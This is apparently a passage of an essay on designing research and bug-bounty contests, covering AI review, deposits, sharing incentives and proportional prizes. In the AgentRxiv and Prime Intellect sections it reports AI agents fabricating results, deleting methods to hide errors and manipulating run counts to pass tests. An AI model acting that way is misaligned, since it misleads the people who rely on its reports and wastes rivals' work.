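Where no automatic test exists, an AI reviewer can screen submissions first, as OpenAI's triage bot did in Parameter Golf. Suppose that 500 of the invented contest's 10,000 submissions are valid, and that an AI reviewer costing $1 per submission passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones to a person for the usual $50 review. The person reviews 1,400 submissions, and the total cost falls from $500,000 to $80,000, but the AI reviewer rejects 50 valid submissions.

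The organiser could make the filter more lenient, so that it passes 99% of the valid submissions and 30% of the invalid ones. It would reject only five valid submissions, but the total cost would rise to $177,000. Each additional valid submission that reaches a person would cost about $2,200. That may be cheap for a serious security flaw, which can do harm if the project misses it.

Occasional reviewing mistakes matter less in a contest with one winner. In the exponential example, discarding a tenth of submissions at random lowers the expected value of the winning one by only about $10,500, because another good submission can replace the best one if it is discarded. Real mistakes are probably not random, though. An AI reviewer may be more likely to reject an unusual approach because it resembles nothing the reviewer has seen succeed, and open contests are supposed to attract such approaches.

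It is also hard to find out how many valid submissions an AI reviewer has rejected. In the example, having a person recheck 200 of the 8,600 rejected submissions would cost $10,000 and probably turn up only one valid submission. The organiser can learn more by mixing in 100 submissions it already knows to be valid, which costs $100 in AI review.

In the batch of reports from Anthropic's scanner, 41 of the 45 findings were real defects, but only five were the vulnerabilities that the scanner had claimed. This suggests that an AI reviewer with the same weaknesses would need a person to judge whether a defect matters, though it would be good at deciding whether the defect is real. The scanner's job was to find flaws, however, and a system built to judge them might do better.

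Contestants can also tailor submissions to the reviewer. If each version of an invalid submission has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten versions will pass 65% of the time. An agent can produce those versions for almost nothing. Contestants who have access to the same reviewing model can test versions privately and submit only the one that passes. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, and charging for each resubmission makes it more expensive to practise on the organiser's reviewer.

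Deposits and AI review can work well together. An AI reviewer checks every submission for free. If it rejects one, the contestant can pay a $50 deposit to have a person review the work, and gets the money back if that person finds it valid. A contestant who is 90% sure their work is valid can expect to lose $5 on average, while one who is 5% sure can expect to lose $47.50. The appeals also show the organiser where the AI reviewer makes mistakes.

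### Restricting who can submit

Reputation is the easiest filter for an organiser with many regular contestants. GitHub uses researchers' track records to decide their access to its bounty, and Stenberg would like to be able to limit submissions by a reporter's history and account age. Such rules favour people who already have a record, as do the ability-based shortlists that Liu and colleagues propose.

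A good record doesn't guarantee a good report either. In December 2023 somebody with a decent reputation on HackerOne sent curl a well-written report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the problem. He asked questions, got nonsensical answers, and closed the report that afternoon. People can also build a reputation with easy submissions, then use it to get attention for poor ones or sell the account.

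Some organisers have temporarily stopped accepting public submissions. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 and asked researchers to keep their findings until August, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. This gave its small security team a rest, but attackers could still use any flaws that researchers were holding back. The pause also didn't reduce the number of reports for long, and by late October curl was receiving about ten a day.

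Since 26 October the project has taken the opposite approach, asking people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public and handling only the serious ones in private. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will help assess it and check the fix. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which he accepts as unavoidable.

### The cases for free and paid entry

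The argument for free entry is strongest when contestants are doing the organiser a favour. Someone who finds a flaw in curl earns nothing for reporting it, and might not report it if they had to pay a fee. The people an organiser most wants to reach may also be the least able to pay, such as a student with a good idea or a researcher in a country where $50 is a week's wages. Contestants also can't be sure that the organiser will judge their work fairly, so even a refundable deposit is a risk.

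But free entry also burdens reviewers and honest contestants. At curl, the reports took up almost all of Stenberg's working days, and he worried about his colleagues' health. He would like companies that use curl to pay for more developers. A sponsor could likewise pay for reviewing submissions to a research contest, but with free entry and cheap attempts, submissions could easily grow faster than the sponsor's budget.

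Free entry makes honest contestants wait. Bynario couldn't report its macOS flaw because Apple had set a quota after a flood of free reports. If Apple had required a $100 deposit instead, the company could have filed the report immediately. If it was 90% sure the flaw was real, the deposit would have cost it $10 on average, since it would lose the money only if it was wrong.

An organiser can combine the two by reviewing each contestant's first few submissions for free and asking for a deposit on any more. In the invented contest, reviewing five free submissions from each contestant would cost the organiser at most $5,000. People who can't afford a deposit could still compete, and those who want to send 500 attempts would risk their own money. But each new account would be worth up to $250 in free reviews, so the organiser would still have to check who its contestants are.

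## Paying contestants to share unfinished work

An organiser's review of a promising submission could often help other contestants, but in most contests they see only the submission's score until the prize is awarded. A contestant who reveals a useful partial result helps every rival and earns nothing for it, so contestants who want to win keep such results to themselves, and their rivals have to rediscover them.

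Researchers share more readily when somebody pays them in another way. The laboratories of the Human Genome Project had guaranteed funding, and in return they agreed to release each DNA sequence within 24 hours of finding it. Their competitor, the company Celera, relied on patents and contracts. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, use the term intermediate disclosure for rules that make work public while it is in progress, as in open-source software. Under final disclosure, work stays private until it is complete, as with patents and journal articles.

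A contest organiser can require contestants to share unfinished work, but they may then work less or delay their submissions. The organiser can also use part of the prize budget to pay them for sharing, and theory gives some idea of how much it needs to pay.

### A race in two stages

Suppose a problem has two stages, and nobody can start stage two without a solution to stage one. The n contestants are equally fast, and the two stages are equally hard. A contestant's chance of solving a stage in the next hour doesn't depend on how long they have been trying. The first person to publish a solution to stage one gets a share s of the prize, and the first to publish a solution to stage two gets the remaining 1 − s. One contestant, the leader, has just solved stage one.

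If the leader publishes immediately, they collect s, and all n contestants start stage two together. The leader wins it with probability 1/n, so publishing is worth

s + (1 − s)/n.

If the leader says nothing, they work on stage two while the n − 1 rivals are still working on stage one. Everyone is equally fast, so the leader finishes before any rival does with probability 1/n, and then collects the whole prize. Otherwise a rival solves stage one and publishes it. The leader has then lost s and has to race for stage two on equal terms. Withholding is therefore worth

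1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − s)/n.

Publishing is worth more than withholding by

((n − 1)/n) × (s − (1 − s)/n),

which is positive when s is greater than (1 − s)/n, or in other words when

s > 1/(n + 1).

| Contestants | Share that stage one must carry | Leader's chance of winning stage two after publishing | Leader's chance after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 56% |
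| 5 | 17% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

With more rivals, somebody else is likely to publish stage one soon, so a leader who withholds their work risks losing a certain payment for a small improvement in their chances. In the invented contest, with 20 contestants and $100,000 in total prizes, the stage-one prize has to be at least about $4,800 to make publishing worth more than withholding. With a $1,000 prize, publishing is worth $5,950 and withholding $9,700. With a $10,000 prize, publishing is worth $14,500 and withholding about $9,300.

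This calculation is a special case of a result by Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*. Their theorem covers any number of stages in a row and contestants of different ability, provided that someone who is twice as fast at one stage is twice as fast at all of them. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards for an earlier and a later stage, and T₁ and T₂ the average times they take the same person. Let α be the strongest contestant's share of everyone's combined ability. Immediate publication is an equilibrium if, for every such pair of stages,

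R₁/T₁ ≥ α × R₂/T₂.

Since α is always less than 1, an organiser meets this condition by paying for each stage in proportion to its difficulty. It can even underpay the early stages somewhat, but by less when one contestant is much stronger than the rest. If one person is as productive as the other 19 combined, α is a half, and the first of two equally difficult stages needs a third of the prize instead of 5%.

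The early stage also needs more money if it is the harder one. If there are 20 equal contestants and the first stage takes ten times as long as the second, the first stage again needs a third of the prize. AI agents could make such cases common if finding the right idea remains slow and an agent can work out the rest in an afternoon.

The Netflix contest is a rough comparison. Boudreau and Lakhani class it as intermediate disclosure because solutions became public while it was still running. Each interim prize was $50,000, a twentieth of the final one. If the stages were equally hard and there were 20 equally fast teams, that would be just enough to make sharing worthwhile. Netflix had thousands of teams, but a handful of them had much of the ability.

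Sharing can save a lot of time. Suppose each of 20 contestants would need a year on average to solve either of two stages alone. If they publish everything as they go, they solve both stages in 1.2 months on average, compared with 3.8 months for someone to finish both if nobody publishes until the end. Banerjee and colleagues show that with many stages, the delay from not sharing can grow in proportion to the number of contestants. These figures assume that 20 people searching at once succeed 20 times as fast as one, which is too optimistic if they all try the same things.

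### When the assumptions fail

The leader's calculation assumes that every rival publishes. Suppose instead that the other 19 contestants keep quiet until they have solved both stages. A leader who solves stage one before anyone else and also keeps quiet then has a 26% chance of winning the whole prize, because no rival will publish a stage-one solution that the others could use. Publishing is better for the leader only if stage one carries at least about 23% of the prize. A payment large enough to keep contestants sharing may therefore be too small to get them to start.

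Banerjee and colleagues suggest recruiting some contestants who promise in advance to publish. By their formula, a share of 16% is enough to make publication the only equilibrium if five of the 20 promise. They compare this with the Polymath project, in which mathematicians work together online on open problems. A core group committed to open discussion, and others followed.

An organiser also has to know the stages and their difficulty beforehand. That is realistic for sequencing a genome, but in much research nobody can tell which early results are part of the solution until somebody has found the rest of it.

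The model also assumes that everyone stays in the race to the end. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, let researchers decide separately whether to join each stage, and account for the time and equipment it takes. They find that a scientist has most reason to publish a partial result at once if it is valuable or was easy to get, if rivals are numerous or strong, if the scientist is relatively weak, or if their time has few other uses. Weak researchers publish because they would probably lose the next stage anyway.

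But sharing can delay the final solution, because contestants are free to leave partway through. In one of Bergstrom and colleagues' examples, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, investigate how a bacterium has spread from songbirds to poultry. Daniela works faster. The first stage, sequencing the genome, brings twice the reward of the second, explaining the mechanism, and takes far fewer resources to start. If they can publish the stages separately, both work on the sequencing, but Elton then leaves because the second stage isn't worth starting for him. If only a complete solution counts, both stay to the end. In this example, the full answer then arrives about 5% sooner on average, even though each has to do the sequencing alone.

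An organiser who pays for partial results should therefore check that the remaining stages are still worth entering. Paying $60,000 for stage one and $40,000 for stage two would get stage one published. Whether 20 people would then stay for stage two depends on how much it costs each of them, since a one-in-20 chance of $40,000 is worth $2,000.

Some communities have found ways to share without giving up the advantage of being first. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, leading genomics researchers agreed to release data as soon as they had it. Others could use the data but would wait to publish until its producers had published a first analysis. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (Azar, Goldwasser and Park, 2016) generalises the idea. In its scheme, rivals pool their data through a trusted intermediary, which gives each of them a result in turn, each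 better than the one before, with enough time in between to publish. If some order and set of results would leave nobody worse off than working alone, the intermediary uses it. Cryptography can replace the intermediary, but the scheme still assumes that everyone contributes their data honestly.

### An experiment with open and closed contests

Boudreau and Lakhani tested intermediate disclosure in a two-week contest on TopCoder. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that compares and annotates genetic sequences. Software tested each submission on 100,000 sequences and scored it for accuracy and speed. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and nearly half were professionals. The researchers sorted them by skill rating and divided them at random into three groups of about 244.

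In the closed group, contestants could see one another's scores and ranks but not the programs. At the end of each week, the top five shared $1,000, with $500 for first place. In the open group, every submission became public immediately, with its code, author and score. The weekly budget was still $1,000, but the top five received half, and the other half went to contestants whose earlier work they had used. Each winner listed the programs they had drawn on and estimated what share of their solution came from each. These answers did not affect the winner's own pay.

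A third group worked under the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

| Result | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Average hours worked | 14.1 | – | 10.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

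The open group produced a much better program than the closed group, even though openness reduced effort, as incentive theory would suggest. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did sent in about three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group. They also reported working fewer hours, although only 60% of contestants answered that question. If those who answered were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650.

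### How less work produced a better program

Contestants in the open group spent much of their time reading other people's programs. Of the 33 who submitted something, 30 did this, and they looked at an average of 34 programs each. They concentrated on early submissions and those with the highest scores. After that, most contestants' scores rose together, close to the best so far. In the closed group, scores moved up and down independently, and people kept working on methods that others had already improved.

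Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and treated each combination as a separate approach. Boudreau and Lakhani then ranked the approaches by the best score anyone in the experiment had achieved with them. Every submission in the open group used an approach from the upper half of that ranking. The closed group put in more effort, but spent part of it on approaches that never produced a good score.

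The benefit went mainly to the top scorers. At the 90th percentile, the final score was 94 in the open group and 47 in the closed one, but the medians were almost the same. That is a good result for an organiser who wants one excellent program.

The open group's submissions were also less varied. The group tried 19 approaches, compared with 27 in the closed group, and concentrated more on the popular ones. By a standard measure, its submissions were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group. Part of this difference arose because the open group made fewer submissions. It tried more approaches per submission than the closed group, and Boudreau and Lakhani accept that they can't fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of reduced effort. But individual contestants in the open group tried fewer approaches (1.7 on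 average, compared with 2.0), although they could see many more.

Convergence did no harm here because the group converged on a good approach. On another problem, the first approach to get a decent score might be a dead end, and everyone could spend two weeks refining it. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, rewards that encourage sharing can similarly lead everyone to work on the same task when several are available. Suppose there are ten independent tasks and ten specialists, each nine times as fast at their own task as at the others. They take an average of 5 months to finish all ten if they work together on one task at a time, but 2.9 months if each does only their own.

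The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group under each set of rules. The differences in submissions and hours are based on dozens of individuals, but each group has only one best score, which a single brilliant contestant could have produced. The third group's best score fell between the other two, which Boudreau and Lakhani regard as support for their result. This support is fairly weak, because three best scores would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if the rules made no difference.

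The groups also differed in their prizes. First place paid $500 a week in the closed group and $250 in the open one, so the smaller top prize may explain some of the drop in effort. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open contests generally produce better work at lower cost, but they expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to hold more generally.

The design discouraged secrecy because contestants could learn their score only by submitting, and in the open group submitting meant publishing. A contestant who wanted to hide a program had to work without feedback. If contestants can instead test their work themselves, a rule that publishes submissions gives them a reason to submit late.

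### EinsteinArena

AI agents change this trade-off. An agent can read every public submission in minutes and adapt the best one for a few dollars, so reuse is much cheaper. Losing some effort matters less if the organiser already has more attempts than it needs. But agents built on the same model may produce similar work even before they copy one another, which makes variety more valuable.

The best-documented open contest among agents is EinsteinArena, which opened on 19 March 2026. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes its first two months. The site poses mathematical problems, such as how to pack circles into a square, for which a program can score any proposed solution. Anyone can see the leaderboard, download the best solutions and the verifier, and read each problem's discussion forum, where agents post ideas,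 questions and failed attempts.

To register, an agent must solve a puzzle. The server sends a random value, and the agent must find a number that, when combined with that value and put through a standard scrambling function, gives a result beginning with k zeros in binary. The agent can only find the number by guessing, which takes about 2ᵏ tries on average. This takes little computation for one account but a lot for thousands. Registration doesn't require identifying the agent's owner.

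The leaderboard shows only each agent's best solution. To take first place, an agent must beat the current record by a minimum amount, which the organisers set separately for each problem. They wanted it low enough to encourage small improvements and high enough to exclude differences caused only by rounding.

By May, agents had improved the best known result on 11 of the 15 problems. Many of the gains were tiny. The record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle, for example, rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. The most striking result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows its exact value in 11 dimensions. The best known construction there had 582 spheres for about 40 years, until a mathematician found one with 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve, a Google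 DeepMind system, later raised the record to 593.

The task on EinsteinArena was to arrange 594 spheres without overlap. The verifier added up the overlaps between the spheres, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early submissions. Another agent found a different arrangement with a score of 0.156, and for a long time several agents, including CHRONOS, made only small refinements to it. Then alpha_omega_agents submitted a new kind of arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others reduced the overlap further. An agent called KawaiiCorgi started from the public solution and reduced the remaining overlaps to almost zero by using a smoother formula that was easier to optimise than the verifier's score. KawaiiCorgi then noticed that some quantities in the solution were very close to whole numbers and rounded them, which produced an exactly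 valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The organisers then had agents extend this work. The agents used the rounding method to reach 600 fairly easily. They found that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared the same 496 spheres, and they reached 604 by adding a different set of 108 to these. So the open contest itself raised the record by one, and follow-up work directed by the organisers added the other ten. That work depended on the method from the contest, but it is not evidence that rivals would have gone from 594 to 604 by themselves.

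The case also shows a benefit and a drawback of early disclosure. KawaiiCorgi could start from a rival's best solution, so it didn't have to search for a good arrangement itself. But while the 0.156 solution led, agents converged on it, much as TopCoder's contestants converged on their leaders' solutions, and further progress required a new kind of arrangement.

Open solutions also require a more reliable verifier. Near the end, the overlaps were smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the verifier could no longer distinguish valid arrangements from very slightly wrong ones. The organisers rewrote it to calculate with 80 digits. Bianchi and colleagues report that they often had to strengthen verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors. When everyone can download the leading solution, a faulty one can spread quickly, as copied invalid entries did in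 Parameter Golf.

Bianchi and colleagues attribute the largest gains to interaction between agents. But they have no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same agents would have found working privately for two months. AlphaEvolve had set most of the earlier records without any such community. Bianchi and colleagues also inferred much of the record of who built on whom from the similarity of solutions, using cut-offs chosen by hand, but two agents can arrive at similar solutions independently.

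They leave the question of incentives open. The leaderboard rewards agents for beating one another, yet KawaiiCorgi's success depended on work that a rival had made public. They also worry that agents will chase quick gains instead of slower, more promising ideas. And because the verifier is public, an agent could perfect a solution privately and submit it at the last moment. Many agents on the site evidently didn't, perhaps because their owners were there for interest or publicity, but a $100,000 prize might change that.

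### Comparing agents that share with agents that don't

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) provides the comparison that EinsteinArena lacks, although its agents weren't competing. Schmidgall and Moor set up automated laboratories, each a team of AI agents that reads papers, runs experiments and writes up the results. The laboratories had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to answer 500 mathematics problems. The model got 70.2% right with a plain prompt. The laboratories could upload their papers to a shared archive and search it.

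A laboratory that could read earlier papers in the archive reached 78.2% after writing 40 papers. Without that access, progress stopped at 73.4% to 73.8%. But the laboratory had written every paper in the archive itself, so the difference of more than four points measures the value of remembering its own work more than the value of sharing with others.

In a more direct comparison, three laboratories that worked at the same time and shared an archive averaged 78.7%, and the best reached 79.8%. Three further runs by laboratories working alone averaged 77.4%. Reading other laboratories' papers seems to have added a little over one percentage point, but with only three runs on each side, the difference could be due to chance.

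Sharing did bring early results sooner. The three laboratories together reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. However, the three spent $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments because each started before the others had published.

Schmidgall and Moor also found that some papers contained invented results. Sometimes an agent deleted the central part of its method to get rid of an error, or wrote code that printed plausible numbers without running the experiment. People had to check the code and output by hand before the researchers could report an accuracy. A paper cost about $3 to produce, so checking it could easily cost more than writing it. In a contest that paid for partial results, contestants would have a stronger motive to submit such papers, and rivals would lose time building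 on them.

### When to open the solutions

Publishing solutions immediately makes most sense when a reliable verifier can confirm them, progress comes in small steps and the general approach is already known. The organiser can choose to publish and pay for only the solutions that set a new record. If attempts were independent random draws, the hundredth would have a one in a hundred chance of being a record, and the same rule would hold for every other attempt, so ten thousand attempts would produce only about ten records. In the invented contest, if an automatic verifier finds the records and a person checks each one for $50 before publication, the review costs about $500, compared with $500,000 for checking every attempt. Sharing should make records more frequent, but they would still be a small part of the total.

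Contestants also need a reason to submit a record when they find it. The organiser could keep the accurate verifier private, as TopCoder did, so that contestants have to reveal their progress to measure it. But this conflicts with EinsteinArena's policy of letting agents test their own work, which saves the organiser from scoring every attempt. Alternatively, the organiser could pay for each record according to the size of the improvement.

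If nobody knows which approach will work, it is better to keep solutions private at first. TopCoder's third group did this for a week. It tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, and its best score was higher, though still well below the open group's. Its median score was about twice that of either other group, which suggests that ordinary contestants benefited from having their own ideas before seeing other people's. This is again a single group, so an organiser can't work out from it how long to wait. It might be sensible to open the solutions when new approaches become rare and most submissions refine old ones. With agents, that could be after a day instead of a week. The organiser should announce the date in advance, because contestants who fear that their solutions will be shared without warning will hold back their best work. Those who know the date may still hold back just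 before it, so early submissions need a separate reward.

Some solutions should stay private even after the contest. Publishing a working attack on widely used software, for example, would help criminals before users had installed a fix. A company may also refuse to enter if the rules would reveal its method to competitors, and an organiser who needs only the result can let the company keep its method secret. If a problem has just one difficult step, such as finding a counterexample, there is no unfinished work worth paying for, because the first person to share anything useful has already solved the problem.

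## Paying for improvements on other people's work

Once solutions are public, each record builds on the one before it, and the organiser has to decide how much to pay for each improvement. Suppose the contestants in the invented contest are trying to reduce an error that starts at 0.200 and can fall by at most 0.100. The organiser could use its $100,000 to pay a fixed $2,000 for every record, to pay $1,000 for each 0.001 by which a record lowers the error, or to reward only whoever holds the record at the end with the full amount. Ana lowers the error by 0.050, then Ben lowers it by another 0.020 and Chen by another 0.005.

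| Contestant | Gain | Fixed bonus | Proportional pay | Prize for the final leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.050 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Ben | 0.020 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Chen | 0.005 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | 0.075 | $6,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |

If the prize goes to the final leader, Chen gets all of it for making a fifteenth of the progress. If Ana had expected that, she would have kept her solution to herself.

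A fixed bonus is easy to exploit. Ben earns $2,000 if he submits his whole gain at once, but he could submit 20 versions, each 0.001 better than the last, and collect $40,000. An agent can make worse versions of his solution for almost nothing, for instance by stopping its training early. The organiser would also have to review 20 submissions instead of one. If every contestant did the same, the money would run out when the error had fallen by only 0.050. With proportional pay, Ben earns $20,000 whether he submits once or 20 times.

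EinsteinArena's records show how much the choice could matter. One of its problems asks for a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible, and the best known value had been 0.9610. Bianchi and colleagues report that several agents refined a shared solution to reach 0.962214. An agent called ClaudeExplorer then raised it to 0.962643 by representing the function in four times as much detail. That last step was about a quarter of the total gain, but a prize for the final leader would have gone entirely to ClaudeExplorer.

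### Why proportional payments add up

Let L₀ be the starting error and L₁, L₂ and so on the errors of successive records, ending with L_T. The gains are then

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

Every error between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total payment depends only on the first and last errors, no matter how many steps there are or who makes them.

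If pay depends only on the size of a gain, it has to be proportional to that size, or contestants can exploit it. When doubling the gain less than doubles the payment, they earn more by splitting a gain across several submissions, and when it more than doubles the payment, they earn more by saving up small gains and submitting them together.

The price can still change as the error falls. The organiser could pay $500 per 0.001 over the first half of the range and $1,500 over the second half. The total would still be at most $100,000, and slicing would still earn nothing extra. This suits research in which the last improvements take the most effort. At a flat rate, contestants stop once another 0.001 costs them more than $1,000, but they may spend far more on it to win a large final prize.

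The organiser should also start from the best public result it can find. If the starting error comes from a crude program, someone might install a standard method on the first day, lower the error by 0.060 and collect $60,000.

### The link to forecasting markets

Market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson devised to combine many people's forecasts, use the same arithmetic. There is one public forecast, and anyone can change it. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, describe the logarithmic version. A trader who changes the probability of the outcome that later occurs from p to p′ receives

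b × log(p′/p),

where b sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is $100, and a trader raises the forecast chance of rain from 50% to 80%. The trader earns $47 if it rains and loses $92 if it doesn't. Another trader who then raises the forecast to 90% earns $12 or loses $69. If it rains, the organiser pays the two of them $59, exactly what it would have paid one trader for going straight from 50% to 90%. Traders maximise their average profit by changing the forecast to what they really believe.

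*A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) extended this idea from probabilities to other solutions with a measurable error, as an alternative to the Netflix Prize format. Abernethy and Frongillo objected that the Netflix Prize gave contestants a strong reason to hide their methods and paid nothing for second place. An improvement of 9.9% would have earned nothing, and one of 20% would have earned no more than one of 10%. If Netflix had spread its $1 million evenly over the 10% improvement, each 0.001 reduction in prediction error would have earned about $10,500.

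In Abernethy and Frongillo's mechanism, contestants take turns changing a single public solution. After the deadline, the organiser reveals the test data and pays each contestant according to how much their change reduced the error. A contestant whose change raised the error loses money, so everyone has to leave a deposit that covers the largest possible loss. In the example, someone who makes the solution worse by 0.010 loses $10,000, and whoever repairs it earns $10,000. The organiser could give the first few contestants vouchers so that they don't have to risk their own money.

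In a contest like Netflix's, contestants would change the predictions directly. They would have to reveal their new predictions but could keep the program that produced them secret. The main drawback is that nobody learns how well they are doing until the organiser reveals the test set's answers. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest freezing the predictions for part of the test set at intervals, then revealing the answers to that part and paying contestants for it straight away.

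An organiser that pays the full value of each gain ends up no better off than without the contest, however good the final solution is. It can't end up worse off either, because the contestants' losses cover any damage. To benefit, it has to pay less than the gains are worth.

Deposits matter less if contestants have a copy of the verifier. They can then check an improvement before they submit it, and the organiser can refuse any submission that doesn't set a new record.

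### What proportional pay misses

Suppose the best error so far is 0.150, and Ana tries a completely new method that reaches only 0.160, so she earns nothing. If she publishes the method and Ben tunes it until the error is 0.130, he earns $20,000. She would have earned more by keeping it secret and tuning it herself.

Such cases occur in research by AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents without internet access tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made the most progress, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. When it could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. If two contestants had each found half of such a pair, proportional pay would have paid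 only the one who added the second half.

Payments also depend on the scale of the score. In EinsteinArena's problem of arranging 594 spheres, only a solution with zero overlap is valid. Suppose that when the best solution had an overlap of 0.156, an organiser had offered $100,000 for removing it all, paid in proportion to the reduction. The new arrangement that reduced the overlap to 0.0119 would have earned its submitter about $92,000. KawaiiCorgi, who started from an overlap of about 10⁻¹⁰ and produced the first valid solution, would have earned less than a hundredth of a cent. An organiser with a problem like this needs a separate prize for a valid solution.

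Contestants may also hold back improvements. Proportional pay gives them some reason to submit early, since a rival who finds part of the same improvement first gets paid for that part. But if solutions are public, each submission also shows rivals what to try next. Suppose Ana has an idea that lowers the error by 0.002 but makes a further reduction of 0.048 possible, and the two steps are equally hard. In the two-stage race described earlier, with 20 equal contestants, publishing immediately is worth $4,400 to her and withholding is worth $4,780. Withholding becomes more attractive if the second step is easier, as tuning often is.

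Lemus and Marshall think withholding is a minor problem on Kaggle. Contestants have to submit to get feedback, Kaggle limits their daily submissions, and the researchers' earlier study found no sign of it. The first two reasons no longer apply if an agent can test its work privately without limit.

### How large a gain must be

Noise in the scores makes some attempts look like progress when they aren't. Suppose repeated scores of the same solution vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, and contestants submit 10,000 attempts that are no better than the starting solution. About nine of them will set records by luck, and the last record will seem nearly 0.008 better than the starting solution. The organiser would get no real progress but would pay nearly $8,000 under proportional pay, $18,000 in fixed bonuses or $100,000 to the final leader.

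A minimum gain can prevent most of this. Suppose the organiser scores both the current record and the challenger m times and compares the averages. If the two are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/m). To keep the chance of ever paying for luck below 5% over N attempts, the organiser can allow each one a chance of at most 0.05/N. The minimum gain is then

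z × s × √(2/m),

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal distribution exceeds with probability 0.05/N. The table gives the minimum when s is 0.002.

| Attempts | z | Minimum, 1 score each | Minimum, 8 scores each | Minimum, 32 scores each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 0.0093 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 0.0125 | 0.0044 | 0.0022 |

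Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the minimum by only a third. Scoring all 10,000 attempts eight times would be expensive, but the organiser can score each one once and give only the best 100 eight fresh scores. It then needs a minimum of 0.0033, because luck in the first score doesn't carry over to the new ones.

Prime Intellect used a similar rule. Its agents had to reduce a model's loss, a measure of prediction error, to 3.28. To claim a record, they had to train the model eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859. An attempt whose true average was 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand, which implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The rule would be too lenient for an open contest, since about ten of 10,000 such attempts would pass.

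In earlier experiments, some agents manipulated the number of runs to pass the test, so Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and their random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Some agents discovered that two methods are much easier to compare when both use the same seed. Using the same seed lets an organiser set a lower minimum, provided that contestants can't tune their work to the seeds it will use.

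Organisers also need to check contestants' own measurements. In the *Efficient Gemma Challenge*, where agents compete to make one of Google's language models run faster, the organisers measure the official speed themselves on prompts that contestants haven't seen.

A minimum also limits slicing. If it is 0.005, Ben can divide his gain of 0.020 into only four records, which earn $8,000 in fixed bonuses. But a minimum discourages people from sharing smaller gains. Two contestants might each have a different improvement of 0.003, neither large enough to earn anything alone. The organiser could let them post these improvements unpaid, then pay each for their part once the combined gain passes the minimum. Luck would still affect each contestant's share, but the organiser would be paying for real progress.

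### Prizes for interim leaders and milestones

An organiser can pay for progress less often, either by rewarding whoever leads on certain dates or by rewarding the first person to reach a set score. A prize for reaching a set score is a coarse version of proportional pay. If the organiser pays $20,000 each time the error falls by another 0.020, contestants earn nothing extra by splitting an improvement into several submissions. But one contestant can lower the error by 0.019 and earn nothing, while a rival who lowers it by another 0.001 gets the full $20,000. If the organiser instead rewards the leader on certain dates, a contestant who stays in front can win several times with the same solution.

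Lemus and Marshall estimated how such prizes would work using the same 57 Kaggle contests as in their study of leaderboards. In their model, the best score becomes harder to beat as it rises. They fitted the model to the ten best teams in each contest, then simulated other ways of paying out the same budget.

The table compares these with a single prize for the final leader. The dates for rewarding leaders are equally spaced. "Tailored" means the organiser chooses the best prize amounts and milestone scores for each contest, and "uniform" means it uses the same ones for all 57 contests. Changes in the top score are in standard deviations.

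| Prize rule | Submissions, tailored | Submissions, uniform | Top score, tailored | Top score, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader on two dates | +13% | +13% | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Leader on six dates | +31% | +30% | +0.039 | +0.039 |
| Everything to the first past a milestone | +31% | −85% | +0.040 | −0.168 |
| Milestone prize plus final prize | +37% | +8% | +0.047 | +0.010 |

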